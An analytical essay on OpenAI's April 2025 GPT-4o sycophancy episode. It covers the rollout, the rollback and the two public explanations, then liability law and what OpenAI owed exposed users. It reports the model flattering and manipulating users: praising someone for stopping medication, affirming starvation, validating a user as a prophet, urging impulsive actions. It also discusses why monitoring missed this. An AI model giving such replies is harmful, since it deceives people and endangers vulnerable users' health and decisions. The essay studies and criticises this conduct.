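Two stories about medication are easy to confuse. The exchange about radio signals coming through the walls was a test, though some accounts attribute it to a user who had really stopped treatment. VentureBeat (2025) traced it to AISafetyMemes, an account that often criticises AI companies, which posted it as an example prompt on Monday 28 April. The second story came from a Reddit user who reported telling ChatGPT that they had stopped their "meds" and begun a spiritual awakening. ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor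 your journey." This user may well have been a real person at risk. Gerken, in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, reports that OpenAI declined to comment on the case. Nobody has established publicly whether the user had stopped taking anything.

Bloomberg reported a test by someone pretending to have an eating disorder. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the tester wrote of embracing hunger pangs and dizziness and asked for affirmations to celebrate them. ChatGPT supplied lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". Since the tester had asked for encouragement, the model may have failed through obedience as much as through flattery. It is still the most worrying of the staged examples, because the model responded with affirmations when dizziness in someone who is starving themselves is a medical warning sign.

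The religious cases are the hardest to classify. Del Valle's *New ChatGPT 'glazes too much,' says Sam Altman* quotes the model telling a user who felt like both "god" and a "prophet" that this was "incredibly powerful". On OpenAI's own forum, in the thread *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?*, one person listed alarming Reddit posts from the previous 12 hours, including one by a user who said the model took them for a prophet. Another person replied that they were the one who had set ChatGPT to find "fellow prophets", and that they had been logging its behaviour for three months. That person may have been joking or the kind of user the others were worried about.

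A staged test is good evidence of how the model would answer a real patient, because the model cannot distinguish a real patient from a pretend one, but it doesn't show that any real patient got such an answer. Reports from ordinary use are fewer and milder. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) describes asking for feedback on an outline and being told that her material was "amazing" and "a game-changer". She enjoyed the praise until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever call one of her ideas second-rate. A Reddit user quoted by VentureBeat said that ChatGPT was now telling a friend with relationship troubles that every negative thought was correct and that the couple should break up. This account is second-hand, but the friend is a more typical potential victim than the testers, and someone who wants advice and likes the answer has no reason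 to post a screenshot of it.

### Why screenshots cannot give a rate

People post the replies that shock or amuse them and ignore the rest, so a collection of screenshots can't show how common such replies were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 million users each received ten replies while the update was live, or five billion in all. If one reply in a million was outrageous, there would be 5,000 outrageous replies. If one in ten million was, there would be 500, which is still enough to fill anyone's feed for a week. A reader of X could not tell which model they were seeing, even though the first would produce outrageous replies ten times as often as the second.

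A single screenshot can leave out earlier messages in which the user told the model how to behave, and it doesn't show what the model remembered about that user. The model's choice of words is also partly random. Del Valle reports that when an editor at The Verge entered the text about radio signals, the reply was more measured. That might have been chance, or the editor might have run the test after OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night. If AISafetyMemes ran its own test on Monday, the bad reply also came after that change, which would mean the new instructions were not enough.

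The complaints show that GPT-4o's behavior had changed, since so many people noticed the same thing in the same few days and OpenAI agreed with them. Measuring how often the model was sycophantic would require a random sample of conversations from before and after the release. Only OpenAI could draw that sample, and it has not published one.

### How quickly OpenAI acted

Lambert thought that OpenAI had handled its response very well, and on speed he was largely right. The company changed the prompt about two days after completing the release and had replaced the model for everyone two days after that, when it could have pointed to its good A/B test results and waited for the complaints to stop. If it had begun the rollback on Saturday, after Altman had conceded the fault, it would have finished on Sunday, about two days sooner. But on Saturday the complaints may have looked like minor ones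 about tone, and a two-day delay while a company works out what is wrong is not a serious failing.

How OpenAI found out about the fault counts more against it. Its tests before release had missed the fault, except for the hands-on testing, which had not stopped the launch. The two days of monitoring might have made up for this, but OpenAI has never said what its internal signals showed apart from users' reactions, and it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's "most vocal users" raised the alarm.

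On 6 June 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company rolled back a version of another model, o4-mini, that it had deployed less than a week earlier, because its automated monitoring had detected an increase in "content flags". Such flags presumably mark content that breaks a rule, and a reply congratulating someone on a spiritual awakening breaks none that a simple filter would recognise. To detect GPT-4o's sycophancy, OpenAI would have needed a monitor built to look for undue agreement.

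### Relying on the public to find faults

In its defence, OpenAI says that no set of tests can catch everything and that "real-world use helps us spot" subtle problems. With any complicated product, some faults show up only when millions of people use it in ways its makers never imagined, and a company that waited to rule them all out would never release anything.

Public complaint works only when the people affected can see that something is wrong. Users notice when a spreadsheet crashes, but a user whose chatbot agrees that strangers are sending them hidden messages thinks the chatbot is working unusually well. Most of the people who complained in April were irritated by the flattery rather than persuaded by it.

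For a product with 500 million weekly users, the public is therefore an acceptable last check for faults that nobody foresaw, but OpenAI had named sycophancy in its own rules and discussed it in this model, so the public was a poor first check for it. Users had not agreed to be testers either, since GPT-4o was the default model. OpenAI has since said that it will sometimes try new versions on volunteers first. That deals with consent, but the volunteers are likely to be the same knowledgeable enthusiasts who spotted the flattery in April, not the people it was likely to mislead.

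A slower release would have exposed fewer people, but only if something had made OpenAI stop it. A stopping rule is meant to do this by setting in advance a condition under which a release halts without further argument. Medical researchers use such rules in drug trials, partly because people who have worked hard on a treatment are good at explaining away early bad results.

OpenAI could have given the update to 1% of users for several days, then to 10%, then to everyone. At each stage, a program could have graded random conversations with the new and old versions for undue agreement. If the share showing it had risen from 5% to 8%, samples of 2,000 from each version would have contained about 100 and 160 cases, a gap that would almost never arise by chance. OpenAI could then have halted the release with at most 5 million people exposed instead of 500 million. Its study with MIT had shown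 that it could do this kind of grading.

A sample that small would not catch a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. It would still have revealed the problem in this case, because the rare dangerous replies came with a great deal of ordinary flattery. The choice of measure matters more than the sample size, since a rule based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or daily use would have led OpenAI to speed up the rollout.

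OpenAI could also have set rules for responding to what people at the company said. If it had decided beforehand to hold a release at 1% while any objection from the expert testers was unresolved, the update would never have reached most users. If it had also decided to begin a rollback whenever a senior executive admitted a fault in the model's behaviour, this rollback would have begun by Saturday.

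### What the rollback restored

OpenAI told users that they were now on "an earlier version with more balanced behavior" but did not say which one. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies it as the version of 20 November 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say it was GG, from late March 2025. Their account is more credible because it draws on interviews with staff and because OpenAI's second explanation refers to "the previous GPT‑4o version", which in ChatGPT was the March one.

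The March version already had a reputation for flattery. Briefly's *Annoyed ChatGPT users complain about bot's relentlessly positive tone* dates the complaints about GPT-4o to late March. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025) quotes a post by Craig Weiss calling ChatGPT "the biggest suckup I've ever met". He wrote it on 18 April, six days before the rollout began, so he must have been describing the March version. Vox's *When an AI tells you you're perfect* (2025) reports that people had found the March update too flattering before the April one made things much worse.

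Altman's Sunday post also blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" for the sycophancy, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries confirm that GG was one of them. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) dates the post to 27 April. According to the newspaper, OpenAI had chosen GG as the replacement by that day. So at about the time the company chose GG, its chief executive publicly acknowledged that GG had the same fault in a milder form. The newspaper reports that OpenAI chose it anyway because it did not want to give up GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

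Returning to the March version was a sound emergency measure. Hundreds of millions of people had used it for four weeks, so OpenAI knew that it ran reliably, and the company could restore it within a day. The March version was also clearly better than the April update. After the rollback, CNN's Anna Stewart asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god, and it replied that no evidence supported the idea in any literal sense. The April update had given far sillier answers, though one polite question is a weak test, and Stewart hadn't claimed to be divine.

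The return to the March version is harder to defend as a lasting solution. The November version was an obvious alternative because it predated the updates Altman had complained of. But users would have lost five months of improvements, and going back might have caused trouble with features OpenAI had added since. It is also uncertain whether the November version flattered people much less, because language models had tended towards flattery for years and nobody has published a comparison of the successive versions of GPT-4o.

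OpenAI could have compared the sycophancy of all three versions by giving each the same weak business plans. If the November version had been no less sycophantic than the March version, keeping the gains in mathematics would have been the right decision. If it had been much less sycophantic, OpenAI would have had to weigh those gains against the risk to its most vulnerable users, with some idea of how large that risk was. Because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, it could not rank its earlier models on it, and chose between them on mathematics, science and coding, which it could measure.

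As a middle course, OpenAI could have restored the March version for a few days, kept the new instruction against flattery in its system prompt, and told users that this version was also too agreeable. It may have done part of this. Goldman describes the revised prompt as the one in place after the rollback, though OpenAI has not said how long it stayed. In its 29 April announcement, OpenAI said only that the restored version was more balanced. This was accurate as a comparison with the April update, but OpenAI did not mention that Altman had criticised both versions.

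## OpenAI's two public explanations

OpenAI published its first explanation on Tuesday 29 April, as the rollback was finishing, and its second on Friday 2 May. The second is more than three times as long, and most of what outsiders know about how OpenAI trained and tested the April update comes from it.

### What each post admits

In the short post, OpenAI admitted that the update had been "overly flattering or agreeable", that such conversations could be unsettling and cause distress, and that "we fell short". It briefly attributed the problem to short-term feedback and did not mention its tests before release, so a reader could easily have concluded that the flattery had surprised everyone at OpenAI. The company also treated the problem partly as a matter of taste. It wrote that with 500 million users, "a single default can't capture every preference", and offered a choice of personalities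 as part of the remedy. That would help people who found the model's manner irritating, but it would do little for someone who liked having their delusions confirmed.

By Friday OpenAI was describing a more serious fault. It wrote that the updated model was pleasing users not only by flattering them but also by validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. It said this could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. OpenAI also disclosed that it had not tested for sycophancy and had released the update despite its expert testers' unease, neither of which anyone could have learned by using ChatGPT. It conceded that its review of general model behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of the dangers it already tracked, and that it had told users too little in its release notes.

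The two posts are consistent, but the first is misleading if read alone. In it, OpenAI described a training mistake, paying too much attention to short-term feedback, but not the mistake of overriding its testers when deciding to release the model, which matters more to a charge of negligence. OpenAI was still investigating on the Tuesday, and whoever drafted the first post may not have known about the testers' objection. But the people who had approved the release did know, so the company could have mentioned it three days sooner.

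### What both posts leave out

Both posts omit the reward weights, all test scores, the margin in the A/B test and the names of the people who approved the release. Engineers often leave names out of reports on technical failures because people who fear blame hide their mistakes, but OpenAI could have given the decision-makers' job titles or seniority.

OpenAI also did not estimate how many users the update had harmed. A week after the release it may well not have known, but it could have said so or promised to find out. Georgetown Law later asked how OpenAI had told affected users that their conversations might have raised safety concerns. Both posts were general announcements on the company's website, and a user who had just had ChatGPT agree that they were a prophet was unlikely to look for them there.

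Leaving out the exact reward weights is easier to excuse than leaving out the A/B test margin and a summary of the testers' comments. The weights would mean little to anyone who didn't know what the signals measured, and they might help a competitor. The margin and summary would have fit in a paragraph that probably could have hurt only OpenAI, and they would have shown whether the release was a close decision or a careless one.

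Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, answered questions on Reddit soon after the first post. Georgetown Law quotes her as saying that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback. TechRadar's *ChatGPT could have multiple preset personalities for you to interact with* reports her reply to a user who asked about customisable personalities. She said her team was working on a default that everyone might find acceptable ("not feasible but we need to get somewhere") and on presets that would be easier to understand than "30 sliders on traits".

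Jang's comments were franker than either post about the impossibility of pleasing everyone, but they added little about what caused the problem. Presets also carry a risk, because the people most harmed by flattery may choose the most flattering one.

OpenAI gave the same basic account elsewhere. According to One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion*, the company said publicly, on Reddit and in private conversations that the sycophancy was a mistake and not an attempt to manipulate users' feelings. This consistency is mild evidence that OpenAI was sincere, although a company that had planned the change would presumably have denied it in private too.

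### Promises that can be checked

OpenAI put no dates or figures on its promises, so it will often be hard to say that it has broken one. An outsider could check some of them, and an investigator with access to the company's records could check most of the rest.

| Commitment | Post | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B test looks good | 2 May | Written release rules, or a launch delayed for this reason |
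| Make sycophancy tests part of the release process | 2 May | A score for each new model |
| Give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision | 2 May | Records of testers' objections and what followed |
| Let more users try models before release, in some cases as volunteers in an "alpha" phase | Both | Invitations to users |
| Test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec | Both | Results for each rule |
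| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | 2 May | New measures besides approval and use |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | 2 May | Release notes |
| Give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction | 29 April | A description of how OpenAI measures it |
| Change training and system prompts to reduce sycophancy | 29 April | A better result than the March version's on the same test |
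| Strengthen safeguards for honesty and transparency | 29 April | A list of the safeguards and tests of their effect |
| Offer several default personalities and real-time feedback | 29 April | Features in ChatGPT |
| Seek "democratic feedback" on default behaviour | 29 April | A consultation that changed something |
| Make personal advice a larger part of safety work | 2 May | Tests and staff assigned to it |

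The first commitment in the table is the most valuable because it fits the April decision almost exactly. OpenAI promised to block launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", which include an expert's feeling that a model is slightly off. But the company did not say who could invoke this rule or how strong an objection would have to be. A manager could still decide that the testers' complaint was minor and launch.

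OpenAI thought the new reward signal from users' thumbs-ups had probably contributed to the problem, but it did not promise to stop using it or to limit its weight. Most of the measures it added in Friday's post were meant to catch a bad model before release. If OpenAI keeps training on users' approval, it will depend heavily on those checks.

### How experts received the posts

Willison (2025) found the first post "relatively thin", though he thought it notable that OpenAI had published such a post on its news site at all. He was delighted with the second, which reminded him of "a good outage postmortem", the kind of report that engineers write after a service fails. The comparison suits OpenAI's timeline and list of fixes, but it suits the diagnosis less well, because a good postmortem normally traces the failure to a confirmed cause, and OpenAI had only an "early assessment".

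Lambert expected people to cite the second post as one of the best summaries of how leading companies decide to release a model. He also gave OpenAI credit for publishing a Model Spec, because its written rule against sycophancy helped show that the flattery was unintended. He thought the public would have been more forgiving of Gemini's historically inaccurate images if Google had published a similar rule about accuracy. Publishing a rule also carries some risk, because critics can use it against the company.

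Adler, the former head of dangerous-capability testing, said he respected OpenAI's decision to say plainly that it had run no evaluations for sycophancy. He hoped it would now test for every goal in the Model Spec. Georgetown Law quotes Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, who warned that fully solving the problem would take "more substantial changes to how models are developed and trained".

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was much harsher. He called the disclosures "far better than nothing" but thought OpenAI had drawn too narrow a lesson. A test for sycophancy deals with the fault that has just occurred, and in his view the company habitually tested for particular faults instead of looking for worrying behaviour in general. He wanted its staff to work out what else might soon go wrong and write tests for it. He also wanted the expert testers to have a veto, so that anyone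 who wanted to launch despite their objection would have to persuade them first. His criticism is fair about tests, but less fair about the promise to block launches on qualitative signals, which can work even if nobody predicted the fault. Mowshowitz himself recognised that promise as a form of veto.

John Pressman, another commentator on language models, complained that the second post had too little detail to show whether the episode was a "deployment booboo" or a "five alarm fire". Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had said enough about its decision to release the update to show that the process was close to a "five alarm fire", but agreed that it had said much less about how the model became sycophantic. He seems right that OpenAI disclosed more about the release. It described its checks in enough detail for outsiders to find fault with them, but its account of the training leaves open several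 explanations for the sycophancy.

Other readers used the admissions against the company. On the day of the second post, Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reported that OpenAI had "admitted that it simply didn't do its homework" and had ignored its expert testers. The wording is unkind but the substance is accurate, and Futurism could not have written it from the first post alone.

### Later repairs as evidence in court

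*Rule 407* (2010) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using safety measures taken after an accident to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a product defect or the need for a warning. The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons. The first was that a repair is weak evidence of fault, since people also make repairs after pure accidents. The committee quoted an English judge, Baron Bramwell, who in 1869 rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". The second reason, which the committee considered stronger, was that people should not have to fear that making something safer will lose them a lawsuit.

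Courts apply the rule to changes in a company's procedures as well as to physical repairs, so it would probably cover OpenAI's rollback, its new system prompt and any sycophancy test it added afterwards. In a negligence case about the April update, a plaintiff's lawyer could not argue that OpenAI's decision to add a test in May proves that it should have had one in April. The lawyer could still argue that the test was necessary, but would have to base that argument on what OpenAI knew before the release.

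*Section 1151* of the California Evidence Code (2020) sets a similar rule for state courts, although it mentions only "negligence or culpable conduct". Both rules have exceptions. Schwartz (2017), in *Subsequent remedial measures*, advises fellow plaintiffs' lawyers that they can use a later repair to show that a precaution was feasible, that the defendant controlled the danger or acknowledged a duty, or that a witness's testimony is unreliable. If OpenAI told a jury that nobody could have built a useful sycophancy test in April 2025, the plaintiff could probably answer that the company was adding such tests a week later. OpenAI could avoid this by admitting that a test had been possible, because the feasibility exception applies only when the parties dispute feasibility. Schwartz therefore tells lawyers to welcome and even encourage a defendant's denials.

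The timing of an injury matters even more. In 1997 the federal committee clarified that Rule 407 protects only measures taken after the event that injured the plaintiff. Someone harmed by the April update on 26 April therefore could not use the rollback to prove negligence, but someone whose harmful conversations with ChatGPT began in June could use both the rollback and the promises of 2 May, because by then they were part of what OpenAI had known and done. The passage in which OpenAI linked sycophancy to mental health and risky behaviour may be the most useful to such a plaintiff.

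### Investigations and admissions

Most courts treat an explanation of an accident differently from the repairs that follow it. *Ponds et al v. Force Corporation*, a 2017 case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, concerned a report that a worker's employer wrote two days after he was injured in a railway accident. The report described the accident, gave the employer's view of the cause and listed seven corrective actions, such as retraining staff to face the direction of travel. The judge followed an appeals court's reasoning that only the changes resulting from an investigation, not the investigation itself, make an accident less likely. He let the jury see the findings but had the corrective actions blacked out. He noted that other judges in the same district had disagreed about whether recommendations deserve this protection.

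In *Rigsbee v. Honolulu, City & County of*, a federal judge similarly refused the city's request to exclude an investigation, although the plaintiff had agreed to leave out its recommendations. A textbook chapter, *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*, describes this as the general rule. Massachusetts, by contrast, also excludes the results of a defendant's own investigation into an accident.

In a footnote to *In re Aircrash in Bali, Indonesia* (1989), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, left open whether studies begun after an accident generally count as remedial measures. The case arose from a 1974 Pan Am crash that killed everyone on board. The court allowed the jury to see a safety report that the airline had commissioned before the crash and completed a day after it. Pan Am crew members had written most of the report as part of their jobs, so the court treated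 it as the company's own admission and not as hearsay.

A judge who followed the majority approach would treat the 2 May post's account of what went wrong, including the missing test and the overridden testers, as admissible because it is OpenAI's own statement. The judge would exclude the list of improvements, at least as proof of negligence in April. "The wrong call" is part of the account of what went wrong, so a jury would probably hear it. OpenAI could ask the judge to exclude the phrase by arguing that its power to prejudice jurors substantially outweighs its value as evidence. It could also tell the jury, correctly, that a company can regret a decision it made with care. The statement that no test for sycophancy existed would do the company more harm, because it describes the situation before the release rather than a judgment made in hindsight.

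### Strict liability in California

Plaintiffs can also sue in strict liability, under which the maker of a defective product pays for the injuries it causes even if the maker took every care. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974), the Supreme Court of California decided that section 1151 does not apply to such claims. Ault was a passenger in an off-road vehicle that fell 500 feet into a canyon in 1964, and he blamed its aluminium-alloy gear box. The jury learned that the maker had switched to iron three years after the accident, and awarded him $700,000. The maker argued that the jury should not have heard about the switch.

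The court disagreed, partly because the section mentions only negligence and culpable conduct, and strict liability requires neither. It also doubted that a mass producer needs encouragement to make repairs, since a company that sells tens of thousands of units would not risk more lawsuits and damage to its public image just to keep one piece of evidence from a jury. Justice Clark dissented because he thought that selling a defective product was itself culpable, and that jurors would read too much into a change that the maker might have made to save money or improve sales.

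The federal rule has expressly covered product defects since 1997, and the Ninth Circuit confirmed in 2019 that it applies in federal court even where California's rule is more lenient. A plaintiff with a strict liability claim could therefore use OpenAI's new tests to help prove a defect in state court in Los Angeles, but not in federal court there. This assumes that a court would treat ChatGPT as a product.

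### Whether candour lessens the blame

OpenAI's candour changes what outsiders know about the release, though it cannot make the release itself more careful. This mostly hurts the company, because the case for negligence depends heavily on facts that it volunteered. The candour is also some evidence against recklessness, since people who don't care about a danger seldom publish an account of how badly they handled it. However, people who care about users can still be careless.

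Candour is more relevant to what should happen next. Criminal courts often give a shorter sentence to someone who pleads guilty early, without treating the offence as less serious. OpenAI similarly deserves a milder penalty and more trust in its later statements, but only to a limited extent, because its confession was incomplete. It left out most of the figures, and its claim that testers had not "explicitly flagged" sycophancy is in tension with what employees later told the *New York Times*.

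Many engineers would say that even this is too harsh. If critics and courts use the second post to show that OpenAI was negligent, the next company will publish only something like the first. The evidence rules add to this problem because they protect a list of improvements but not an account of what went wrong. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a client to describe its remedies at length and say very little about the causes, which is roughly what the post of 29 April does.

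The counter-argument is that companies also explain themselves to protect their reputations. By 2 May, critics had called the first post thin and journalists were pursuing the story, so OpenAI's reputation was at risk. Praise from Willison and Lambert suggests that the second post did protect it. The court in *Ault* reasoned similarly about repairs, and if it was right, large companies don't need lenient treatment to behave sensibly.

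Self-interest explains the first post much better than the most damaging parts of the second. Users could see the flattery, so OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to remove it and announce the fix. The missing test and the testers' objection were hidden from users, and disclosing them was not an obvious way to win customers. The company may have feared that its staff would leak them, and some employees did eventually talk to reporters. But a mixed motive doesn't make the disclosures less useful to users or other developers, so it is a poor reason to withhold credit.

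Critics can reward candour without softening their verdict on the release, but they have to treat concealment as a separate wrong, so that a company caught hiding a missing test fares worse than one that admits to it. This is difficult in practice because companies that stay silent often aren't caught.

Compulsory investigation deals with that difficulty more directly. In the Bali case, the jury also saw a report by the Federal Aviation Administration, which had begun investigating Pan Am five days after the crash. The judges held that admitting the report did not punish the airline for its openness, because the law already required Pan Am to cooperate. But Congress barred the accident reports of another agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, from use in lawsuits for damages, so injured people must prove the facts from other evidence. Under either rule, the investigation does not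 depend on the company's goodwill. No comparable body investigated chatbot failures in April 2025, so OpenAI decided how much the public would learn that week.

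## What OpenAI owed its users after the discovery, and what it did

By 2 May 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn the April update and publicly explained what had gone wrong. Hundreds of millions of users had used ChatGPT while the update was live, and some had received replies that the company now thought unsafe. What OpenAI owed them depends only partly on whether the release was negligent, because both the law and ordinary morality place duties on someone who discovers that they have created a danger, even innocently.

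### The duty to deal with a danger one has created

American law does not generally require anyone to rescue a stranger. *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty* (Abraham and Kendrick, 2019) quotes a textbook passage in which an expert swimmer with a boat and a rope at hand may lawfully sit on the dock, smoke a cigarette and watch someone drown.

The position changes when a person has created the danger. Under section 321 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the 1965 summary of American tort law, anyone who realises, or should realise, that their earlier act has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent that harm. This applies even if they had no reason to expect any danger when they acted. Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed recent research on this rule for Jotwell, adapts an example from its 1934 version. Mel lends his car to a neighbour, reasonably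 believing that it is safe. That evening his wife mentions that the brakes felt sluggish, but Mel doesn't tell the neighbour. The next day the brakes fail and the neighbour is injured in the crash. Mel may be liable for failing to pass on the warning, even though he was not at fault when he lent the car.

The rule survives as section 39 of the Restatement (Third). *Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties* (Schwartz and Appel, 2011) warns judges about parts of the new Restatement that would expand liability, but it describes section 39 as a return to familiar law. Engstrom also cites a 1978 California case that is closer to OpenAI's position, in which a doctor had fitted a patient with the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, before its dangers were known. Once they were known, the doctor had a duty to warn her.

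Under this rule, a reasonable error in releasing the update would not excuse OpenAI for failing to act afterward. It owed its users reasonable care once it knew or should have known what the update was doing, which was Sunday 27 April at the latest.

The rule covers only physical harm, so it could help a user who stopped taking medication but probably not one who lost money or fell out with a spouse. The harm must also be characteristic of the conduct. A man who takes a friend to a basketball game has no duty under this rule if the friend slips on the stairs, because taking someone to a game doesn't create that sort of risk. An over-agreeable model, by contrast, does create the risk that it will encourage dangerous plans. Even then, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant took too little care. Courts also seldom use the rule. According to the research that Engstrom reviewed, 32 jurisdictions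 have adopted it, but courts cite it often only in Texas and West Virginia.

Abraham and Kendrick doubt that the law needs a separate category for such duties. A driver who doesn't brake for a pedestrian has also failed to act, but this is usually treated as ordinary careless driving. The same reasoning applies to most of what OpenAI did after the rollback, because it kept producing new replies every day and ordinary negligence law covers any carelessness in them. The special rule matters most for people whose harmful conversations had already ended, since OpenAI could only wrong them further by staying silent.

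### Warnings and recalls

Product law has more specific rules. Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) on product liability makes a seller liable for failing to warn after a sale if a reasonable seller would have done so. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012) sets out the four conditions:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
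- The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume they don't know of the risk.
- A warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Roderick Jenks was seriously injured in 2006 when he fell off the back of a golf car at a racetrack. Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of someone who had died in a similar fall had asked the manufacturer, Textron, to put a warning on the back of its cars. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for details but apparently told nobody else at the company. The judge allowed the plaintiffs to argue at trial that Textron should have warned people after the sale. He added that the test is what a reasonable seller would assume people knew, regardless of what the victim actually knew. So OpenAI could not rely solely on the sycophancy having been in the news.

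The duty to recall is much narrower. Medmarc's *Post-Sale Duties* explains that, under section 11, a seller is liable for not recalling a product only if a statute or regulation required the recall, or if the seller chose to carry one out and did it carelessly. Bexis (2024), who blogs about the defence of drug and device makers, calls the complaint that a company "should have recalled sooner" "garbage".

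California is stricter with manufacturers. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1223. Negligence* (2025), a plaintiff can win by proving that a manufacturer learned of a danger after the sale and failed to recall, repair or warn when a reasonable manufacturer would have, and that this failure was a substantial factor in the harm. In one case cited with the instruction, a manufacturer had told the owners of its machines about safety problems and offered to fix them for $500, but the court held that a jury could still find it negligent. In another, the court said that a manufacturer cannot delegate responsibility for safety to its purchasers. By that reasoning, letting ChatGPT's users pick a less flattering personality would not be enough if the default remained dangerous.

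These rules are designed for products that have left their maker's control, and whether ChatGPT is a product is disputed. They are still a useful guide to what reasonable care involves. The law limits recall duties largely because recalls are expensive. A car maker has to trace owners who may have moved or sold the car, persuade them to visit a garage, and pay for a new part in every vehicle. OpenAI, by contrast, runs its models on its own servers. It changed the system prompt overnight and replaced the April update for everyone in about a day, without users having to do anything.

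Giving users notice was nearly as easy. OpenAI knows who its account holders are and can show them a message the next time they open ChatGPT. It also stores their conversations unless they delete them or turn storage off, so it could probably have worked out who had used the April update. OpenAI therefore had very few of the good reasons that makers of old machinery often have for not reaching the people at risk.

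### The moral duty to make amends

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the philosopher W. D. Ross listed several basic duties, each of which holds unless a weightier one overrides it. One is the duty of reparation, which arises from a person's own wrongful act. If the release was a reasonable error, OpenAI committed no such act, and this duty doesn't strictly apply. Ross's duty not to harm others would still have required OpenAI to remove the danger.

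Later philosophers have explained why even a blameless person may owe something more. Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most people would think badly of the driver if he felt only what a bystander feels, and would understand if he wanted to do something for the family. John Gardner argued that when a person fails to do something he had a reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. On that view, if OpenAI had a reason not to mislead a user in April, it had a reason in May to correct the false belief its model had given them.

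In *Making Amends* (2009), Linda Radzik argues that wrongdoers should improve themselves, repair the harm and communicate respectfully with the people they have wronged. The last requirement is hard to meet with a general announcement. A restaurant that has served spoiled fish and knows which customers ordered it should call them, even if it has put a frank notice in the window.

These sources support five duties: to withdraw the dangerous version, warn the people exposed to it, look for harm, fix the cause and prevent a repeat. The duty to look for harm has the least direct support in law, but a developer that doesn't know who was hurt, or how, can hardly carry out the other duties well.

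### Withdrawal and the hundred days after it

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gives most of the later dates in GPT-4o's history. The rest come from Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Its head of safety systems briefed staff on protecting vulnerable users |
| 7 August 2025 | Made GPT-5 the default model and removed GPT-4o, which it restored within days |
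| September 2025 | Announced and confirmed that it would switch some sensitive conversations to another model |
| October 2025 | Updated GPT-5 to recognise distress better, and set a target for more daily users |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced GPT-4o's retirement |
| 13 February 2026 | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

OpenAI withdrew the April update within five days of starting to release it. But it returned users to the March version of GPT-4o, which Altman had also criticised as sycophantic, and GPT-4o remained the default for another 100 days.

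Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that throughout that spring and summer ChatGPT was "a yes-man echo chamber for some people". It told a mother in Maine that she could speak to spirits from another dimension. It told a recruiter in Toronto that his mathematical formula would break the internet, and advised him to alert national security agencies. The newspaper doesn't say which version of the model each person was using, so some of these conversations may have begun before the rollback or during the few days of the April update. But they show that returning to the March version had not ended the problem.

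Outsiders soon doubted the repair. On 8 May Steven Adler, who posts as sjadler, asked whether ChatGPT was "actually fixed now" and ran his own tests. The model still sided with the user in some tests and contradicted the user for no good reason in others. One person's tests cannot show how the model behaved with millions of people, but Adler completed his within ten days of the rollback. OpenAI could have tested the March version just as quickly and published the results.

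### Whether anyone told the exposed users

OpenAI has not publicly answered Georgetown Law's question about how it informed the users who had been exposed. It published two posts and Altman commented on X, but no public record up to December 2026 shows that OpenAI messaged the people who had used the April update or marked the affected conversations in their histories.

The people most affected were also the least likely to notice. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) asked 24 students new to machine learning to fix two faulty programs with the help of two chatbots, one designed to endorse their misconceptions and the other to correct them. The students did significantly worse with the sycophantic chatbot, yet they rated both as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference. The study was small, and its sycophantic chatbot was harder to spot than the April update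 because it agreed with mistakes without lavish praise. But it suggests that many users who had received bad advice in April would not have realised it.

OpenAI could have sent a notice of two or three sentences, saying that ChatGPT had been too agreeable between 24 and 29 April and that anyone who had relied on it for a decision about their health, money or relationships should ask again or talk to someone they trust. The earlier example of Hand's formula assumed that the update would seriously harm 50 people, at a cost of $1 million each. If 50 people were still at risk when the notice went out, and it cost $100,000 to prepare, it would be worth sending if it had a one in 500 chance of protecting each of them. If the risk were a hundred times smaller, that chance would have to be one in five, which is a lot to expect of a notice. But this counts only serious harm, and a notice would also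 help people with lesser problems, such as a bad business plan.

OpenAI could easily have reached its users, and the arguments against a notice, though reasonable, are weak reasons for sending nothing. A notice would have worried many people who had used ChatGPT only for everyday tasks such as finding recipes. Someone who believed they were being persecuted might have taken it as proof that the company was trying to silence their only ally. A message sent only to people with troubling conversations would have reached fewer people who didn't need it, but OpenAI would have had to search private conversations to find the recipients, and many users would object to that. These concerns are good reasons to ask psychiatrists to help with the wording, or to send everyone the same mild message.

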